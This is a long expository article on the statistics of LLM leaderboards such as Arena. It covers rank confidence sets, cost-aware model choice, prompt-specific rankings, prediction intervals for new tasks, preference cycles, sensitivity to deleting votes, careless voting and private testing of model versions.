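Net benefit is the value of a treatment's effect minus its cost, so this rule already includes price. Suppose a company values each extra preferred answer at 1 cent, and model A leads model B by 40 points, with an interval from −9 to +89. The order is unresolved, but at the estimated lead, people would prefer A's answer about 115 more times than B's in every 1,000 comparisons. That makes A worth up to $1.15 more per 1,000 answers. If A's lead were instead 5 points, with an interval from +3 to about +8, the order would be resolved, but A would be worth only about 14 cents more per 1,000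 answers.

It would be a poor choice to ignore the unresolved 40-point lead to save a few cents, or to pay an extra dollar for the resolved 5-point lead. Cost should therefore decide between two models when the expected difference in quality is small compared with the difference in price. Whether the interval contains zero is a poor guide to the size of the quality difference. The advice from Avelar Menendez and colleagues works best for models that are unresolved and close in score, as many neighbouring models on Arena are.

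#### When the highest score is not the best choice

Choosing the highest score is best supported when all the scores are equally precise. Gupta and Miescke (1986), in *On the Problem of Finding the Largest Normal Mean under Heteroscedasticity*, note that with equal sample sizes no other rule that treats the competitors alike does better. Gupta and Bansal (1997) extend the support for choosing the highest score to designs that measure every difference between competitors with equal precision.

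When sample sizes are unequal, the model with the highest score can be less likely to be the best one than a model chosen at random. Suppose an established model is very slightly better than nine new ones, and has so many votes that its score has almost no error. Each new model has about an even chance of scoring above it by luck, so the established model comes first in only about 1 sample in 512. A random choice would pick it 1 time in 10. This comparison treats every wrong choice as equally bad, but the ten models in this example are nearly equal, so a wrong choice would make almost no difference to the user.

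A buyer who cares about expected quality can allow for unequal precision by moving each score towards what they would have expected before seeing the votes, and moving imprecise scores further. If the buyer's prior expectation for a model is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and the score $S_i$ has standard error $s_i$, the adjusted estimate is

$$\mu+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s_i^2}\,(S_i-\mu)$$

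Carbon scored 1,526 with a standard error of about 5.1, and Argon scored 1,522 with a standard error of about 2.6. A buyer who expected leading models to score about 1,500, with a standard deviation of 15 points, would adjust these to 1,523 and 1,521 and still choose Carbon. If the buyer instead expected a standard deviation of 8 points, the adjusted scores would be 1,518.5 and 1,520.0, and Argon would be the better choice.

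If all the scores are equally precise and the buyer has the same expectation for every model, this adjustment never changes the order. It does shrink the gaps between models, which matters when the leader costs more. Part of the leader's measured lead is, on average, due to luck, so a buyer who takes the full lead at face value will tend to overestimate how much better a model the higher price buys.

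#### Using the candidates as a shortlist

*Decision curve analysis*, a paper on evaluating medical prediction models, takes a position between these two. It supports using statistical tests to help decide which options are reasonable, then choosing among those by expected benefit. For a leaderboard, this would mean choosing among the candidates for first place by quality, price and speed together.

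Choosing the cheapest candidate would be risky, because a model can stay on the list just because it has few votes. A safer rule is to choose the cheapest model for which the data rule out an unacceptably large shortfall against any rival. At 3.4 standard errors, for example, Muse Wonder could be as much as 25 points worse than Argon, which would give Argon a 53.6% win rate against Muse Wonder. A buyer who accepts that shortfall could choose between the two on price. A new model with a much wider interval would fail this test even with a higher score than Muse Wonder's.

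#### Whether to collect more votes

Uncertainty also affects whether it is worth collecting more data before choosing. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* defines the value of new information as the expected net benefit of choosing with it, minus the expected net benefit of choosing now. The upper limit is the value of learning the true difference exactly. If a model leads by $d$ points with standard error $\sigma$, and the buyer considered every possible gap equally plausible beforehand, that limit in points is

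$$\sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)-d\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. For the interval from −60 to +80 points, the limit is 9.8 points. For the interval from −2 to +3, it is 0.3 points. A company choosing between the first pair might gain from running its own trial, while a company choosing between the second pair has almost nothing left to learn from more votes of the same kind.

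## Why ranks for a particular kind of prompt are less certain

Arena's overall ranking averages over the prompts that visitors happened to send. A company that wants a model for one kind of work, such as writing code, needs a ranking for that kind of prompt, but the same votes give much weaker evidence about that ranking.

An average can also hide large differences between kinds of prompt. Suppose model A leads model B by 40 points on coding prompts but trails by 15 on everything else. If 30% of prompts are about coding, A leads overall by about 1.5 points. If that share falls to 25%, B leads by about 1 point, although neither model has changed.

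The mix of prompts on Arena changes over time. LMArena (2025) examined votes from 17 April to 25 July 2025, the period covered by its public dataset of about 140,000 votes. The shares of coding and hard prompts had risen, while the shares of maths and creative writing had fallen. About a third of recent prompts counted as hard, and slightly more than half were in English. About 30% of votes came from later rounds of a conversation, in which two new models continue from an earlier answer. Including those votes lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick.

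### Letting utility depend on the prompt

Avelar Menendez and colleagues use a contextual Bradley-Terry model, in which each language model has a baseline utility plus an effect for each feature of the prompt:

$$\theta_i(x)=\beta_{0i}+x_1\beta_{i1}+\dots+x_d\beta_{id}$$

The numbers $x_1,\dots,x_d$ describe the prompt. If the features are tags, $x_k$ is 1 when the prompt has tag $k$ and 0 otherwise. Model $i$'s baseline utility is $\beta_{0i}$, and tag $k$ adds $\beta_{ik}$ to it. The chance that one model beats another still depends only on the difference between their utilities, but that difference now varies with the prompt.

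The fit is still a logistic regression. To rank the models for a given $x$, Avelar Menendez and colleagues calculate the gap between each pair of models, along with its standard error, then count resolved pairs as before. The main change is that there are more unknowns. For ten models, an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit estimates nine independent differences, while the contextual fit with ten tags estimates 99: nine for the baseline and nine for each tag.

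Ranking models separately for each kind of prompt means making many more estimates from the same votes. Suppose 10,000 people compare A with B and all of them pick a winner. The standard error of the overall gap is about 3.5 points. If only 1,000 of those votes are on maths prompts, the standard error of the maths gap is 11 points. A lead therefore has to exceed 22 points in maths to be distinguishable from zero, compared with 7 points overall. These thresholds are for a single pair chosen in advance, and comparing many pairs requires larger leads.

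Fitting each task separately has the same problem. *Low Rank for Rank*, which proposes sharing information between related tasks, also fitted each task separately, using Arena votes on 30 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was first in maths, but its rank set there was still 6.1 positions wide on average. With a fifth of the votes, the average width was 21.6.

The contextual model needs somewhat less data because it assumes that tag effects add up. Ten tags can occur in 1,024 combinations, far too many to estimate separately, so the formula gives the Math tag the same effect whether or not the prompt also has the Code tag. The model can then predict a ranking for a combination that hardly ever occurs, but that prediction may be wrong if the effects don't actually add up.

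### Ten models and ten tags

Avelar Menendez and colleagues applied this method to ten widely used models in the 140,000-vote dataset. Three of the tags, Math, Code and Creative Writing, name a type of task. The other seven are Specificity, Complexity, Creativity, Technical Accuracy, Problem Solving, Domain Knowledge and Real World. A prompt can have several tags. For example, a request for five brand names combining Lego and résumé building was tagged Domain Knowledge, Specificity and Technical Accuracy.

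They dropped ties and split longer conversations into separate comparisons, which they treated as independent. For prompts with exactly one tag, they calculated 95% marginal rank sets. The 95% coverage applies to one model at a time. The results for five tags are below, with each model's predicted rank followed by its rank set.

| Model | Code | Creativity | Specificity | Problem Solving | Math |
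|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 2 (1–4) | 3 (2–7) | 3 (2–9) | 3 (1–8) | 3 (1–7) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3 (1–6) | 5 (2–9) | 2 (2–9) | 1 (1–8) | 5 (1–8) |
| Grok-4 | 5 (3–8) | 1 (1–2) | 1 (1) | 9 (6–10) | 2 (1–7) |
| Qwen-Max | 1 (1–4) | 4 (2–9) | 10 (6–10) | 2 (1–8) | 1 (1–7) |
| o3 | 6 (4–9) | 6 (2–9) | 4 (2–9) | 6 (1–9) | 7 (2–10) |
| Gemma 3 | 8 (4–9) | 8 (4–9) | 7 (2–10) | 5 (1–8) | 10 (7–10) |
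| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 (1–8) | 7 (2–9) | 5 (2–9) | 4 (1–8) | 4 (1–7) |
| Mistral Small | 7 (4–9) | 2 (1–7) | 6 (2–10) | 7 (1–9) | 6 (1–8) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9 (6–10) | 9 (4–9) | 9 (2–10) | 10 (8–10) | 8 (5–10) |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 10 (9–10) | 10 (10) | 8 (2–10) | 8 (1–10) | 9 (7–10) |

Most of the sets are wide, with an average of 6.75 of the ten positions across all ten tags. Only two of the 100 sets contain a single position, those for Grok-4 (first for Specificity) and Amazon Nova Pro (last for Creativity). For Problem Solving, eight of the ten models could be first, including Nova, whose set contains every position. Code has the narrowest sets, with an average of 5.3 positions.

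The predicted ranks vary with the kind of prompt, but the sets establish a change for only two models. Grok-4 is first for Specificity and sixth or lower for Problem Solving, while Qwen-Max is in the top four for Code and sixth or lower for Specificity. Avelar Menendez and colleagues conclude more broadly that rankings vary substantially with the kind of prompt. They also call ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 robust generalists, and both models have predicted ranks in the top five for every tag.

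Each of the other eight models has at least one rank that appears in all ten of its sets. DeepSeek-R1, for example, could rank anywhere from second to sixth for every tag. The sets therefore do not show that these models' ranks depend on the tag, although a direct test of the tag effects might detect smaller changes.

#### What the baseline means

Avelar Menendez and colleagues compare these results with what they call intrinsic rankings. They calculate these rankings by setting every tag to zero, so an intrinsic rank is a rank for prompts with no tags, although the name suggests a model's general quality. An overall ranking would instead use the average frequency of each tag.

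Grok-4 moves from third in the intrinsic ranking to first for Specificity, and Qwen-Max moves from fourth to tenth. The intrinsic ranking applies to prompts with no tags, and the Specificity ranking applies to prompts with only that tag. Neither kind of prompt is necessarily common. A typical maths problem, for example, would probably have the Problem Solving tag as well as Math.

The results for o3 suggest that prompts with a single tag don't represent ordinary use well. Nine of the ten models also appear in the 45-model ranking by Neuhof and Benjamini, and o3 has the highest overall score of the nine. Yet its predicted rank is between fourth and seventh whichever single tag a prompt has. However, the rank sets are wide enough to be consistent with both results.

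#### Combinations of tags

Avelar Menendez and colleagues also predicted ranks for two combinations of tags that were more realistic. Complex coding prompts had six tags: Code, Complexity, Domain Knowledge, Problem Solving, Real World and Technical Accuracy. According to the main text, creative prompts had Creativity, Creative Writing, Real World and Specificity, but a figure caption lists only the first two.

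Qwen-Max ranked second for complex coding, with a set of ranks from 1 to 3, and ninth for creative prompts, with a set from 4 to 10. Grok-4 ranked last for complex coding and first for creative prompts, and each of its sets contained a single rank. The sets were generally narrower for coding. Avelar Menendez and colleagues suggest that there may have been more data on coding prompts, or that people may have found the models easier to tell apart on them.

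Grok-4's last place for all six tags together looks odd because, for single tags, it was predicted to be first for Domain Knowledge, third for Complexity and fifth for Code. The additive formula can produce this result. Suppose Grok-4 leads a rival by 30 points on untagged prompts, and each of the six tags reduces that lead by 15. It then leads by 15 points on a prompt with any one of the tags, but trails by 60 on a prompt with all six. If the tags overlap in what they measure, so that a second or third tag changes little, the formula will exaggerate the difference, an error that the rank sets do not account for.

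#### How much data the results rest on

The dataset has about 140,000 votes, but many of them involve none of these ten models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* lists 53 models and 128,287 comparisons. Ten models form 45 of the 1,378 possible pairs, so if all pairs were compared equally often, about 4,200 comparisons would be between two of the ten. Popular models are compared with each other more often than that, but a fit restricted to comparisons among the ten would still use a small part of the dataset.

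Grok-4 has the most striking results but relatively few votes. It had fewer than the 2,000 battles required for Neuhof and Benjamini's 45-model table. If it had 2,000 battles spread evenly over 52 opponents, about 350 would be against the other nine models here, and perhaps 230 would remain after excluding ties. Even before splitting the votes by tag, the gap between Grok-4 and a well-measured model would have a standard error of about 23 points. The rank sets account for that uncertainty, but their normal approximation becomes less reliable when so few votes are used to estimate a baseline and ten tag effects.

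The number of sets is another reason for caution. With 100 marginal sets at the 95% level, as many as five could be wrong on average, and the most surprising results are the most likely to be among them. When scores are equally precise, distinguishing one model from nine others requires a gap of about 2.7 standard errors. A Bonferroni correction for all 45 pairs under all ten tags would raise that to about 3.9. The published tables give ranks but not gaps, so they do not show whether Grok-4's first place for Specificity would meet the higher threshold.

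The meaning of a tag also depends on the language model that Arena uses to assign it, so a rank for "maths prompts" covers only the prompts that this model labels as maths. When Arena replaced Llama 3 70B with DeepSeek V3 as its classifier, the share of prompts in the instruction-following category fell sharply, mainly because the new classifier was more selective. LMArena had chosen the classifier by comparing its labels with those of four larger language models, and counted a label as correct if at least two of the four agreed on it.

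### Longer prompts

In a second study, Avelar Menendez and colleagues used prompt length, measured in tokens (words or parts of words), as the only feature. They used about 55,000 votes from an older Arena release to compare five models: GPT-3.5, Claude 2.1, the small open model Vicuna-7b and two 2023 versions of GPT-4. The rank sets are simultaneous, so the 95% confidence level applies to all five models together at any one prompt length.

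| Tokens in prompt | GPT-4-1106 | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 2.1 | Vicuna-7b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14–87 | 1 | 2 | 3–4 | 3–4 | 5 |
| 131–239 | 1 | 2–3 | 3–5 | 3–5 | 2–5 |
| 240–350 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–5 | 3–5 | 1–5 |
| 470–973 | 1–3 | 1–5 | 2–5 | 2–5 | 1–5 |
| 1,127 or more | 1–5 | 1–5 | 1–5 | 1–5 | 1–5 |

GPT-4-1106 is alone in first place for prompts of up to about 240 tokens. As prompts get longer, the sets of possible ranks widen until, from 1,127 tokens on, every model could hold any rank.

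It would be easy to conclude that people cannot tell the models apart on long prompts. But the result comes largely from the shape of the formula. With length as the only feature, the estimated gap between two models is a straight line, $a+bx$, where $x$ is the number of tokens. Its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(a+bx)=\operatorname{Var}(a)+x^2\operatorname{Var}(b)+2x\operatorname{Cov}(a,b)$$

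The standard error of the gap is smallest near the typical prompt length in the data and grows on either side. For very long prompts, the terms containing $b$ dominate both the gap and its standard error, so whether the pair is resolved depends only on whether the slope $b$ is clearly different from zero. Avelar Menendez and colleagues found no clear difference in slope between any two models, so every pair is unresolved under the formula at extreme lengths.

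If there are few votes on long prompts, the formula mostly extends a trend from shorter prompts, and the predicted ranks can be badly wrong. Vicuna-7b, in last place for short prompts, is predicted to be first for every prompt over 455 tokens, including prompts too long for it to process. Avelar Menendez and colleagues present this as a reason to report uncertainty alongside predicted ranks, and Vicuna's rank set does include every position at those lengths. But the set accounts only for sampling error around a straight line, so it may not have its stated coverage if the true relationship is curved.

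The exact figure of 1,127 tokens means little, because all five sets already cover every position from 1,122 to 1,123 tokens, and two of them then narrow for the next three lengths before widening again. This is probably noise from simulating the critical value separately at each length. Avelar Menendez and colleagues note that their method also works with curves. Using it that way would be a useful check, as would a separate fit to only the long prompts.

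### Variation between tasks

The wide sets for tags and long prompts would narrow with more votes on those prompts. But models can be better at some tasks than others, so their ranks on a new kind of task would still be uncertain even if every existing rank were known exactly.

#### Subjects and wordings in MMLU

Neuhof and Benjamini separate these sources of variation in the same MMLU data they used to test an indifference margin. The data cover 15 models, 57 subjects and 100 wordings of each prompt, and MMLU has right answers instead of preference votes. The average difference in accuracy between two models is the same however the answers are grouped, but its standard error depends on what counts as one observation. The standard error is $s/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of observations and $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the models across those observations.

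Suppose one model is 2 percentage points more accurate than another on average. If its lead varies between subjects with a standard deviation of 8 points, the standard error over 57 subjects is 1.06 points, and the lead is 1.9 standard errors. If its lead varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error over 100 wordings is 0.1 points, and the lead is 20 standard errors. The second calculation is strong evidence that the model would stay ahead on the same questions in new wordings, but it doesn't show whether the model would stay ahead on new subjects.

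The real results followed this pattern. The models were almost as clearly separated with wordings as the observations as they were when every answer counted separately. With subjects as the observations, the rank sets overlapped, and three models could be fourth. The smaller number of subjects did not explain the difference, because using only 57 wordings gave results similar to using all of them. Subjects therefore added more variation to the ranking than wording did. Within a single subject, questions also added more variation than wording.

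In clinical knowledge, the rank sets formed several distinct groups, but in virology almost all the models were equivalent. Neuhof and Benjamini found that in 27 of the 57 subjects, at least 14 of the 15 models could be in the top three. A model that is clearly ahead on the full exam may therefore have no detectable lead in the subject a user cares about.

#### Predicting a rank on a new task

Adding subjects makes a model's average over subjects more precise, but it does not determine the model's rank on a new subject. For new tasks, Neuhof and Benjamini construct a rank prediction interval, which is built to contain a model's true rank on a new task with a stated probability. A rank confidence set applies to tasks already in the data.

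To build a prediction interval, the method takes a model's confidence set for each known task and sorts the lower ends and the upper ends separately. The interval runs from a low value in the first list to a high value in the second. In the MMLU example, which used 47 subjects and held back ten others for testing, it ran from the 12th-smallest lower end to the 36th-smallest upper end.

The guarantee rests on treating the new subject as one more draw from the same source as the known ones. The lower end of its confidence set is then equally likely to take any place among the 48 lower ends, so the chance that it falls below the 12th-smallest of the known ones is at most 12 in 48, or 25%. The same holds at the upper end. The new subject's confidence set may also be wrong, with a probability of up to 5%. These chances add up to at most 55%, so the guaranteed coverage is only 45%.

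All 15 models met the 45% level on the ten held-back subjects, but 45% is a weak guarantee. With the same 95% confidence sets, guaranteeing 90% would require a wider interval, running from the smallest lower end to the largest upper end across all 47 subjects.

Simulations in the same paper show that extra data can do little to help. The table gives average interval widths for ten models without ties, as a share of the full range of ranks. The prediction intervals use the same 50% allowance for differences between tasks as the MMLU example. "High spread" means that the true scores vary more between tasks and the measurements are noisier.

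| Spread | Measurements per task | Confidence set for one task | Prediction interval from 20 tasks | Prediction interval from 60 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 25% | 48% | 47% |
| Low | 200 | 2% | 22% | 21% |
| High | 10 | 54% | 95% | 96% |
| High | 200 | 7% | 60% | 59% |

Taking twenty times as many measurements nearly eliminated the uncertainty about a known task. It also narrowed the prediction intervals, but when the spread was high, they still covered about 60% of the range. Tripling the number of tasks made almost no difference, because the remaining width came from real changes in the models' ranks from task to task.

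A prediction interval can be wide for different reasons. On TabArena, which compares prediction methods on 51 tables of data, two leading methods, CAT and RealMLP, had identical prediction intervals. CAT had wide confidence sets on most of the tables, so its rank on those tables was uncertain. RealMLP had narrow sets on some tables and wide ones on others, and it was more reliable on tasks that involved predicting a number. Someone with a new task of that kind would learn more from the separate results than from the combined interval.

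Neuhof and Benjamini did not calculate prediction intervals for Arena, because its tags overlap and so do not form separate tasks. Even with ten separate categories and a 95% confidence set for each, the method could guarantee at most about 77% coverage, and only by using the full span of all ten sets. The guarantee would also require the new task to come from the same distribution as the old ones, so it would not cover a company whose prompts are unlike those of Arena's visitors, however many votes Arena collected.

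## Errors that a rank confidence set does not count

A rank confidence set accounts only for chance variation between one sample of votes and another. Its 95% guarantee assumes that a single utility per model describes people's preferences reasonably well, that the votes are independent draws from the population of interest, and that the models and prompts stay the same while votes are collected. If any of these assumptions is false, more votes may only narrow the sets around the wrong ranks.

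### When one utility per model does not fit

The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent a cycle, in which most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), cycles occur when different qualities decide different comparisons. They can also arise among people whose own preferences are perfectly consistent. Suppose users fall into three equal groups:

| Share of users | Order of preference |
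|---|---|
| One third | A, B, C |
| One third | B, C, A |
| One third | C, A, B |

Suppose two thirds of a leaderboard's users prefer model A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If every pair gets the same number of votes, each model wins half its battles, so the best fit gives all three the same utility and all three have true rank 1.

Now suppose A–B and B–C get 1,000 votes each but C–A gets only 100. An unweighted fit puts A 90 points above B, and B 90 points above C. It predicts that A would beat C 74% of the time, although two thirds of users prefer C. If A–B were the rare pair, the order would be B, C, A, and if B–C were the rare pair, it would be C, A, B. In all three cases, enough votes in the same proportions would shrink every rank set to a single position.

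Arena reweights the votes to prevent this. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, states that the scores remain unbiased however Arena sets the sampling probabilities. This holds for the best-fitting utilities if every pair of models is sometimes compared. But if Arena retires A before adding C, there are no votes between them to reweight, and the fit will rank A above C based only on the other two pairs.

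Even with equal weights, the true rank depends on which models are on the list, because the best-fitting utilities then follow each model's average win rate against the others. In the example, adding a near-copy of B raises A's average from 50% to 56% and lowers C's to 44%. A now leads, although nobody's opinion of A, B or C has changed.

More votes can reveal a cycle, but they can't turn it into a ranking. The fit predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, and with 100 votes on each pair, the observed win rate of 67% is more than three standard errors away. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) studies general tests of whether any set of utilities could have produced given results.

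#### Users who disagree

Disagreement among users can also be invisible in the votes. *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, by Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, gives an example in which 60% of users rank six models in the order a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. Votes on every pair split 60–40, and the best fit follows the majority's order. With enough votes, the rank set for model a would contain only first place, even though 40% of users like it least.

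Haghtalab and colleagues describe a second population that produces the same vote shares. It has ten equal groups with different rankings, and everyone's favourite is a, b or c. Any user in this population who tries the top three models will find their favourite, whereas 40% of users in the first population would be trying the three models they like least.

An analyst cannot tell these populations apart from separate votes, however many there are. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a general result that pairwise votes alone cannot identify the mix of preferences, and that people would have to rank three or more answers. Several votes from the same person can serve a similar purpose if the analyst knows who cast them. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows that, with enough comparisons, an algorithm can approximately sort users into groups and fit a separate Bradley-Terry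 model to each.

Haghtalab and colleagues use a standard called local stability to judge whether a leaderboard represents its users. A list of the top $k$ models fails this standard if more than $1/k$ of users prefer the same excluded model to every model on the list. In the split population, the top three fail because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to all three.

They tested this standard with simulated users based on Arena's 140,000-vote dataset. The users came from 20 groups, one for each of the 20 largest prompt categories, and each user's preferences varied around their category's ranking of 20 models. When preferences varied little within groups, the Bradley-Terry ranking failed the standard for the top four and the top five models. With more variation it failed only for the top five, and with a great deal of variation it met the standard at every size. An alternative ranking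 method met it in every case.

This is modest evidence that Arena's order does not reflect the preferences of large groups of users. The simulation treats each category's estimated ranking as a group's true preferences, but those rankings are based on fewer votes, so some of the apparent disagreement is sampling error. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) also uses the language, task and date of Arena votes to question the use of one ranking for everyone.

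#### Effects missing from the fit

A fit can also be wrong because it omits something that influences the votes, such as which answer appears first. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *OSCAR*, for rankings that use language models as judges and estimate each judge's sensitivity to quality. Showing every pair in both orders cancels the direction of a position bias, but the estimate of the judge's sensitivity is still too low. If a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time, its estimated sensitivity falls to about 36% of the true value when the answers are close in quality.

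Leaving position effects out of the model can change the ranking when judges differ in their biases. On MT-bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, the fit without a position effect ranked Claude-v1 first. Adding the effect put GPT-4 first, in agreement with human votes. More judgments would have made the fit without the effect more precise but would not have corrected it.

If all of Arena's voters had the same position bias, placing the answers at random would shrink the gaps between models but keep their order. Random placement would not cancel a preference for a trait of the model itself, such as writing long answers.

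### When the models or prompts change

Arena's fit combines votes from periods with different mixes of prompts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that non-English prompts rose from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that Arena retired early has votes only on the older mix.

The same paper simulated the effect with four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on one task but only 20% on the other. The first 1,000 battles were mostly on the task that suited B, and the next 1,000 mostly on the other. When D was retired halfway, the final ranking was completely different from the ranking when all four models stayed. D's early losses still counted, and it had no later battles to offset them. The missing battles also changed the order of the remaining models.

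Those win rates are extreme, so the simulation shows that retirement can distort a ranking, but not how much it usually does. The simulation also treats the ranking from the full history as the true one. Someone choosing a model today would care more about today's prompts, but the full history averages over old and new prompts. More votes help only if they are recent and include every model of interest, which is impossible once one of those models has been retired.

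According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models by April 2025 but officially listed only 47 as retired. Arena now publishes a list of all models retired from battles.

### Removing a handful of votes

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes someone would have to delete from a dataset to change its top-ranked model. Checking every possible set of votes would take far too long, so they estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models. Surprising results contribute most, and a loss with a fitted probability of 10% moves the gap nearly twice as much as a loss between equally rated models. They delete the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead, then refit the ranking without them and check the new order. Refitting confirms every reversal they report, but the method can miss others.

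The results for human votes are below. The fourth column uses Arena's old interval-based ranking rule, which allowed shared places.

| Dataset | Votes | Deletions that change the top score | Deletions that change which models share first place | Random 1% deletions that keep the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) | 29 (0.05%) | 77% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) | 125 (0.4%) | 100% |
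| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 (0.2%) | 160 (1.5%) | 100% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 (0.2%) | 25 (0.1%) | 100% |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 (2.7%) | 92 (2.7%) | 100% |

In both of the deleted Chatbot Arena votes, a version of GPT-4 had lost to a much weaker model, and deleting the votes moved it past another version of GPT-4 into first place. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare the answers, it picked GPT-4's both times. The votes could still be valid, because a model that should win 90% of its battles against a weak opponent should also lose 10% of them.

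#### Is this only a near-tie?

A rank confidence set would mostly have accounted for the two-vote result. Deleting a random 1% of votes typically shifts the gap between two models by only a tenth of its standard error, yet it changed the leader in 23 of 100 trials. The gap between the top two models must therefore have been less than a tenth of a standard error. A fresh sample would have reversed their order almost half the time, and any valid rank set would have included first place for both.

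Huang and colleagues found that their result depends on close rivals. Changing the leader took 38 further deletions after they removed every battle involving the second-placed model, and 63 after they removed those involving the second- to fifth-placed models. They still consider the ranking remarkably sensitive, since 63 votes are only 0.1% of the data.

Most of the data involves neither of the two models being compared. The dataset has 64 models, so an average model took part in about 1,800 votes, and 63 deletions are 3.5% of that. MT-bench has six models with about 1,100 votes each, and its 92 deletions are about 8% of that. The two datasets differ much less when deletions are measured as a share of an average model's votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it uses expert voters and carefully designed questions. Having only six models probably also explains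 much of the difference.

The results for shared first places show that using intervals does not remove the sensitivity to deletions. However, a model joins or leaves a shared first place as soon as two intervals start or stop overlapping, which is a smaller change than a new leader. Search Arena therefore needed fewer deletions to change which models shared first place than to change which model had the top score. Any rule with a threshold has borderline cases, including the rule that decides whether a pair is resolved.

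#### Worst-case deletion and random sampling

Huang and colleagues argue more broadly that a result can be statistically significant and still depend on a small share of the votes. Suppose, for example, that 10,000 people compare A with B, and A wins by 5,098 to 4,902, a lead of 1.96 standard errors. Deleting 197 of A's wins, or 2% of the votes, puts B ahead. Deleting 197 votes at random instead would reduce A's lead of 196 votes by about 4 on average, with a standard deviation of 14.

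A confidence interval describes random variation, and a random sample would almost never leave out so many votes for one side and none for the other. Worst-case deletion is relevant if something other than chance could have added votes that mostly favor one model. In the example, the result would be wrong if 2% of the votes, all for A, should not have counted.

More votes make a near-tie less likely to flip by chance, but they don't increase the share of votes that someone would have to delete to reverse it. With a true lead of 10 points, that share approaches 3% as the number of votes grows. With a million votes, the same lead would be about 29 standard errors, and deleting 3% of the votes would still reverse it.

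### Repeated and careless votes

The usual standard errors treat every vote as independent, but Arena lets visitors cast as many votes as they like. One person's votes are likely to share a language, a range of subjects and a taste in style, so ten votes from one person give less information about the population than one vote from each of ten people.

Suppose each person casts $m$ votes that bear on the same gap, and any two of those votes have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the estimated gap is then

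$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

times what it would be with independent votes. If 1,000 people cast ten votes each and $\rho$ is 0.1, the variance is 1.9 times as large, and the 10,000 votes are worth about 5,300 independent ones. More votes from the same people help less and less. Even with unlimited votes, these 1,000 people could never provide more information than 10,000 independent votes, so new voters are more valuable than further votes from old ones.

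In January 2024, Arena had fewer than three votes per person on average, so correlation among each person's votes may have little effect unless a minority of visitors cast most of the votes. Analysts can correct the standard errors by treating each person's votes as one cluster, but this requires knowing who cast each vote, which Arena's basic fit does not use. Liu and colleagues cluster judgments by prompt, and their 95% intervals contained the true value in 94.4% to 95.2% of simulated cases. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) reviews models designed for dependent comparisons.

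Clustering does not make the voters representative. *The Leaderboard Illusion* notes that a released set of 33,000 Arena conversations has dozens of questions about Star Trek and none that mention Chaucer. More votes from the same kinds of visitor would only make the estimate of their preferences more precise.

#### Votes cast at random

Some visitors may vote without reading the answers. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) replaced 10% of the votes in the 57,477-vote dataset with random ones and tracked three models. Llama-2-13b-chat rose from 39th to 34th place, Mistral-7b-instruct fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7b-chat stayed in 21st. Zhao and colleagues note that nobody has measured how many of Arena's visitors vote without reading the answers.

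These moves look mostly like extra sampling noise. If 10% of voters choose at random, every win rate moves a tenth of the way towards 50%, so a true win rate of 60% becomes 59%. With unlimited votes and equally weighted pairs, the order would stay the same. More votes therefore solve this problem. Because the gaps shrink by about a tenth, restoring the lost precision takes about 23% more votes.

More votes do not remove the error from careless voting if the carelessness follows a pattern. If hurried visitors tend to pick the longer answer, models that write longer answers will rank too high no matter how many people vote. Arena adds style terms to its fit, but they can correct such a bias only as far as the chosen features capture it.

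Careless voters are also hard to identify by their disagreement with others. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to rate answers to open-ended questions on qualities such as reasoning and organization, with clear instructions and unlimited time. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the students' highest score was 0.27, and several scores were below zero.

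Rank confidence sets also don't account for people voting dishonestly to promote a model. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) studies this problem together with accidental instability.

### Private testing of several versions

Developers can influence a leaderboard by choosing which of their models appear on it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 private versions on Arena before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested ten. A developer could see the scores and release only the best version. The paper argues that this selection inflates scores and favours the few companies that used private testing heavily.

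In the paper's simulation, the best score among 20 versions was about 50 points higher than a single entry's score. Arena disputed an earlier estimate of 100 points and put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

These estimates differ largely because Arena simulated identical models, which can gain only through luck. A rough calculation supports Arena's figure. With 3,000 votes, a third of them ties, a score has a standard error of about 5 points, so the highest of 50 such scores is on average about 11 points (2.25 standard errors) too high. To gain 50 points from 20 versions, their scores would need a standard deviation of about 27 points. Luck alone would produce only about 5 points with 3,000 votes each, so the larger estimate depends on real differences between versions or on much smaller samples.

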